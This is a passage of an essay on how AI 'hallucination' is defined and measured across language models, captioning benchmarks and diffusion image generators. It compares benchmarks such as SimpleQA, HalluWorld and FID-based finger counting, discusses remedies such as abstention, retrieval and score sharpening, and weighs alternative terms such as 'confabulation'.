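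This denominator can make two models with similar numbers of errors look very different. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA tests, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 28% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about 30%. But Gemini was right on 71% and almost never declined to answer, while Claude was right on 37% and declined about a third. The Artificial Analysis formula would give Gemini a hallucination rate of more than 90% and Claude one of about 50%. These rates fairly describe what each model does when it doesn't know the answer, but they don't mean Gemini's users would see twice as many false answers.

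A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In one set of Artificial Analysis rankings, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. In another set, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, with 57% of its answers right, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. The company therefore also publishes an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A model that declined every question would score zero, which is higher than the score of any model with more wrong answers than right ones.

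GPT-5.5 did much better on a reading test than on a recall test. When Liu and colleagues asked it to find values in long records of computer commands for *HalluWorld*, it was wrong only 0.9% of the time. On AA-Omniscience, which tests recall, it failed to get 43% of the questions right. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty, and finding a value is easier than writing a summary. Still, a buyer who saw only one of these numbers would have a poor idea of how the model performs on the other task.

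Google's FACTS suite tests models separately on stored knowledge, web search, supplied documents and images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a summary written by an AI system and lightly edited by people, reports that even the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time and score below 50% on the image tasks.

### Telling the model how wrong answers count

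Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to show how accuracy scores can discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. They tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, the software returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

This check cut wrong answers by 10 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%. But accuracy also fell, by 3 to 13 points, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

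Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which are scoring rules for wrong answers and abstentions stated in the question itself. The check raised every model's score by 3 to 12 points out of 100 when the open rubric deducted one point for each wrong answer, and it raised accuracy by one or two points when the open rubric had no penalty.

The result without a penalty is weaker evidence for open rubrics than it seems, because the researchers changed the remedy. Since abstaining could not help, they asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. Accuracy therefore improved because the model had a second attempt, and the same method might have worked without an open rubric.

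Stating the penalty helped even without the check. Under a one-point penalty for wrong answers, Grok's score rose from 2 to 22 when the question included the scoring rule, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 18. The models must have had some information about which answers were doubtful, and they used it once the penalty was stated. They were still overconfident. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models would have scored higher by always abstaining.

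Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be. The experiment also shows only which version of a model a developer would prefer. Nobody trained a model on open rubrics to see whether it would hallucinate less in ordinary conversation.

One prominent ranking has already changed its incentives in a different way. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index weights AA-Omniscience accuracy at 10% and the "non-hallucination rate" at 5%. Suppose a model knows half the answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses them all, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, which adds one point to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 0% to 100%, which subtracts five, so the model now scores four points higher by abstaining.

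### Counting fingers and marking captions

Developers of image generators usually rely on the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A neural network trained to recognise objects turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and spread of those numbers for real and generated pictures. A lower FID means the two sets of pictures are more alike. But a set of generated hands can have realistic skin, lighting and poses even if many of the hands have an extra finger.

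Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, tested whether FID reflects such errors. They trained diffusion models on three collections in which the number of objects followed a fixed rule. One contained simple shapes, another contained mugs, apples and clocks, and the third contained 5,050 photographs of hands with exactly five fingers. When the hand model generated pictures, a classifier set aside those too blurred or deformed to count, and a detector counted the fingertips in the rest.

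FID correlated strongly with blurring and deformity (above 0.88) but was a poor measure of counting errors. A better FID tended to go with fewer counting errors for the mugs, apples and clocks, but with more for hands.

Fu and colleagues also tried a mathematically more exact sampler. With 25 steps, it reduced the share of hands too deformed to count from 18.1% to 9.3%, while counting errors rose from 13.0% to 14.5% of all pictures. They conclude that the better sampler makes counting errors worse. But it also left more hands clear enough to count, so the choice of denominator matters here as much as it does for SimpleQA answers. As a share of countable hands, errors hardly changed, from 15.8% to 16.0%. With 50 steps, they did rise slightly, from 15.8% to 17.2%.

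Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against relying on FID. They trained a model to generate each hand together with a simple outline of it. With the more exact sampler and 50 steps, counting errors fell from 16.0% to 9.7% of pictures, and deformed hands from 7.2% to 4.6%. But FID got worse, rising from 23.4 to 32.1, so a developer who looked only at FID would have rejected the model that drew better hands.

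Another problem is that benchmarks for models that describe images go out of date. Most contain errors from particular models, so a detector might score well by learning those models' error patterns. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, published in August 2026, therefore asked people to invent the errors. Its dataset contains 18,400 answers from five models and 1,600 human-written answers in four languages. Of the human-written answers, 400 are originals and the rest are corrected translations. Annotators marked each error as an invention, a mischaracterisation, misread text, a miscount or something else.

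The annotators agreed with one another more often about the human-written answers than about the models' answers, and the human-written answers were about as good for comparing detectors. When ten models acted as detectors, their scores on the human-written answers correlated at 0.71 to 0.92 with their scores on answers from each of the five models.

The benchmark uses errors written by people, such as "three sheep" under a picture of two. The person who writes this has not hallucinated, and no faulty attention head or missing fact produced the error. The benchmark still works because a detector that compares an answer with an image needs nothing else. This supports using one name for a type of output. But human-written errors can't be used to test whether a detector recognises the process that goes wrong inside a model, and the researchers accept that methods relying on internal signals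 need adapting.

### The case for a common framework

Liu and colleagues see these problems as a reason to define hallucination carefully rather than give up on measuring it in general. They ask what is being measured when someone claims to reduce hallucinations by 40%. If researchers state the reference world, what information the model can access and which source takes precedence in a conflict, readers can tell whether two rates are comparable. A summariser's rate would still differ from a rate for stored facts, but readers would be less likely to confuse them.

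HalluWorld applies this to three kinds of task. In the simplest, a character moves around a grid of rooms, and a program tracks where everything is. The researchers can leave the rooms unchanged and vary what the model is shown, such as a list of objects or a map drawn in text. They can also put up a sign that contradicts what the character has already observed, and the rule is that the model should go by the observation. The other tasks use chess positions and records of an AI agent working at a computer's command line. Software marks the answers, so nobody has to decide case by case what counts as a hallucination.

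A model's input can greatly affect its error rate. GPT-4o-mini's error rate was 18.8% with lists of objects and 39.5% with drawn maps. Extra information can also increase errors, even when it is accurate. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 made errors on 28.4% of the questions without a notice board and on 42.0% with an entirely accurate one.

In the grid, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what was visible from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about the consequences of actions from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps. But the trade-off did not appear at the command line, where Sonnet improved on every type of question as it reasoned more.

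Liu and colleagues conclude from such uneven results that hallucinations have distinct failure modes. But their categories may not match those modes. In the grid, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 25.3% of questions about causes and only 0.1% of questions that tested whether it recognised the limits of its evidence. At the command line, it was wrong on 0.9% of the questions about causes and 23.1% of those about limits. If "causal hallucination" were a single failure, a model that rarely made it in one task should not make it so often in another. Another possible explanation is that the questions about causes were harder in the grid and those about limits were harder at the command line.

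HalluWorld also defines hallucination broadly enough to count every wrong answer, including failures to work out which squares a flood will reach. Many people would call these reasoning errors. A high score therefore shows that a model keeps track of a described situation, but it is little evidence of whether the model would invent Adam Kalai's birthday.

### What each remedy can fix

Liu and colleagues' framework also helps to sort remedies by what they change. Retrieval changes what the model can see. Training a model to abstain changes when it makes a claim. Other methods alter the model's internal processing or filter its output. The three running examples show how little these remedies overlap:

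| Remedy | Wrong birthday | Littler alert | Six-fingered hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | Helps if someone has published the date | No help, since the software had the article | No help |
| Training to abstain | Helps | Helps only if the software learns to omit doubtful details | No help |
| Suppressing neurons | Might help | Could help or do harm | Would need different components |
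| Sharpening the score | Does not apply | Does not apply | Should help |
| Filtering unstable output | Helps if the guesses vary | Helps only if repeated summaries vary | Helps in part |

**Retrieval.** Adding both scientists' profiles to the prompt removed nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors in Hu and colleagues' test. But retrieval can't supply a birthday that nobody has made public, and more text does not always help, as the accurate notice board in HalluWorld showed. A system that follows retrieved documents closely will also make fewer mistakes from memory but pass on more of the documents' mistakes, as Pythia did with the falsehoods that Sadi and colleagues planted.

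**Abstention.** The SimpleQA experiment shows that abstaining can remove many factual errors, but it also loses some correct answers. How well a model can learn to abstain depends on the type of error. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, Llama learned to decline questions where it had little information much more readily than those where a strong association misled it. Apple's software would have to learn to write something less specific, such as that Littler had won a match, because a notification that says "I don't know what this article is about" is useless.

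Turning down the neurons that Gao and colleagues identified might stop a chatbot from inventing a birthday, but neither follow-up study found a clear reduction in wrong answers when researchers switched such neurons off. Turning down the neurons might also have made the Littler alert worse, because it tended to make models follow a supplied passage less closely.

Suppression has worked better on Whisper, where switching off certain attention heads reduced the text it invented when transcribing noise. But those heads have no counterpart in an image generator, and engineers would have to search again for what to switch off for every model and every error.

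**Sharpening the score.** If image generators draw extra fingers because they learn too smooth a score, making the score sharper should help. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, do this while the picture is forming. For data consisting of single numbers, they replace the learned score s with

s − α · s″,

where s″ is its second derivative and α sets the strength of the correction. The second derivative is large where the score bends sharply, which is mostly in the gaps between clusters, so the correction pushes samples out of the gaps and leaves the rest nearly alone. Out of 100,000 numbers, those that fell in the gaps dropped from 250 to 28.

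They adapted the method to Aithal and colleagues' pictures of shapes, in which no shape should appear twice. The share of pictures with a repeated shape fell from 6.0% to 2.1%. But the share of blank pictures rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, and the share of good pictures stayed at 92%. The correction pushed samples away from wrong pictures but did not guide them toward correct ones.

Whether this is a success depends on the definition of hallucination. Chandran and colleagues count only the repeated shapes, and by that measure the rate fell by almost two-thirds. Fu and colleagues' rules for the same kind of picture also classify a blank one as a counting hallucination. With blank pictures included, the rate rose from 7.3% to 7.4%.

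Bhosale and colleagues instead penalise smoothness during training. Their method reduced faulty hands from 23.3% to 5.2% in one type of diffusion model, but only from 19.7% to 16.5% in another. The size of the larger improvement is uncertain, because the same type of model had an untreated fault rate of 11% in another comparison in their paper. The method also reduced illegal chess positions from 71% to 56%. It would not help with the second track on the Glenfinnan Viaduct, because a two-track bridge is an ordinary thing to draw.

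Methods that avoid odd pictures can also make a generator's output less varied. Bhosale and colleagues compared their method with dynamic guidance, which steers each picture towards a recognisable class. They measured *precision*, the share of generated pictures that look like real ones, and *recall*, the share of the variety in real pictures that the generator covers. Dynamic guidance had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.23, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for their own method. They take the low recall as a sign of *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of pictures. Their figures for dynamic guidance come from the original dynamic guidance paper, so the test conditions may have differed.

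Aithal and colleagues' filter discards pictures whose predicted final form keeps changing. It removes most bad hands but also about a fifth of the good ones. Chandran and colleagues found a likely reason. Their warning sign, a large second derivative midway through generation, also appeared in some pictures that developed a fault that later disappeared. A filter that acts on early instability will discard some of these pictures.

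The two-answer check on SimpleQA is a similar filter. It would probably have caught the wrong birthday, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts. But it would miss an error the model repeats every time. If Apple's software wrote that Littler was champion whenever it read that article, its summaries would agree with one another and still be wrong.

### Ideas and mistakes that travel with the word

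Similar filters for text and pictures are an argument for a shared name. Fu and colleagues say that attention to hallucination in language models inspired much of the interest in diffusion models' hallucinations. Researchers in both fields now look for errors by checking what changes when a model tries again or keeps refining its output. Hansen and Wang use a related signal for models that predict scenes. This method might have spread without a shared name, because statisticians have long treated disagreement between repeated predictions as a sign of uncertainty. But someone who wants to improve image generators is more likely to read about chatbots if researchers in both fields use the same term.

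Calling different failures "hallucination" can also lead people to apply an argument about one failure to another that it doesn't cover. Fu and colleagues cite Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem as evidence that language models can't be fully reliable at detecting faulty pictures. The theorem is about models that generate arbitrary facts they have rarely seen, such as birthdays. It doesn't limit how well a model can count fingers in a picture it has been given. Models do often miscount fingers, as Alzahrani and colleagues' tests of similar pictures suggest, but for other reasons.

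Commercial descriptions are often broader than the tests behind them. Vectara says its newer summarising test gives a more accurate ranking of how likely leading models are to hallucinate, without limiting the claim to summaries. DEV.co's guide warns readers not to generalise from that test. Artificial Analysis also has what it calls a hallucination leaderboard, based on the facts models have stored. A customer choosing a chatbot for medical questions could consult either ranking and reasonably believe it covered the whole problem.

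Detectors create the same risk. A company might test one on answers to trivia questions, advertise it as a hallucination detector and sell it to a newspaper that wants to check its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on one set of errors and found that they did little better than chance on another, even though both sets involved a source text. The newspaper would need to see results on news summaries before relying on the product.

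### Keeping, qualifying or replacing the word

Liu and colleagues want to keep the word "hallucination" and define it more precisely, because they think banning or replacing such an established word is unrealistic. They are probably right about everyday speech, since most users have no other word for a chatbot's inventions. A common word also makes research easier to find. But using it without qualification will continue the present confusion, and a good definition helps only if people state the reference world each time they publish a rate, which few headline writers will do.

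"Confabulation" is the most popular replacement, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for it in 2023. In medicine it means producing false memories without intending to deceive, as some people with brain damage do when they can't remember something. The term suits the wrong birthday, because the model fills in missing information. It suits the Littler alert less well, because the facts were in the article, and it hardly suits a sixth finger at all.

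Researchers have also begun to use "confabulation" in conflicting ways. Kim and colleagues apply it to errors that persist under every wording and setting they try. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who check whether a model's repeated answers agree in meaning, used it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong date every time confabulates by the first definition but not by the second. Researchers who replace "hallucination" with "confabulation" would therefore still need to specify which kind of error they mean. The new term also comes from medicine, so it does not fully answer the objection that AI researchers should stop naming model errors after patients' symptoms.

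Replacing the word "hallucination" is more practical for pictures. "Artifact" is already the established word for a structural fault in an image, and using it avoids having to explain in what sense a six-fingered hand is false. The term would not cover the viaduct's second track, which is a factual error in a picture.

The remaining option is to add a qualifier, as Fu and colleagues do with "counting hallucination". A qualifier is useful if it helps the reader check the output or repair the model. "Unfaithful to the source" is useful because it identifies what to compare the output with. "Legal hallucination" is too broad to help, since it covers both invented court rulings and misread ones, which need different remedies. Distinctions can also be too fine. The annotators in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* often disagreed with the expected label about whether an error was an invention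 or a mischaracterisation, so separate rates for the two would be less reliable than a combined rate.

Qualifying the word "hallucination" seems the best choice for published measurements, because it adds only a few words and doesn't require everyone to change their vocabulary. Instead of a hallucination rate of 2%, a developer could report that 2% of news alerts contradicted the article, or that the model gave wrong answers to 2% of the questions about birthdays. Readers would then know what each percentage was calculated from, and could see that the first doesn't cover questions about birthdays.
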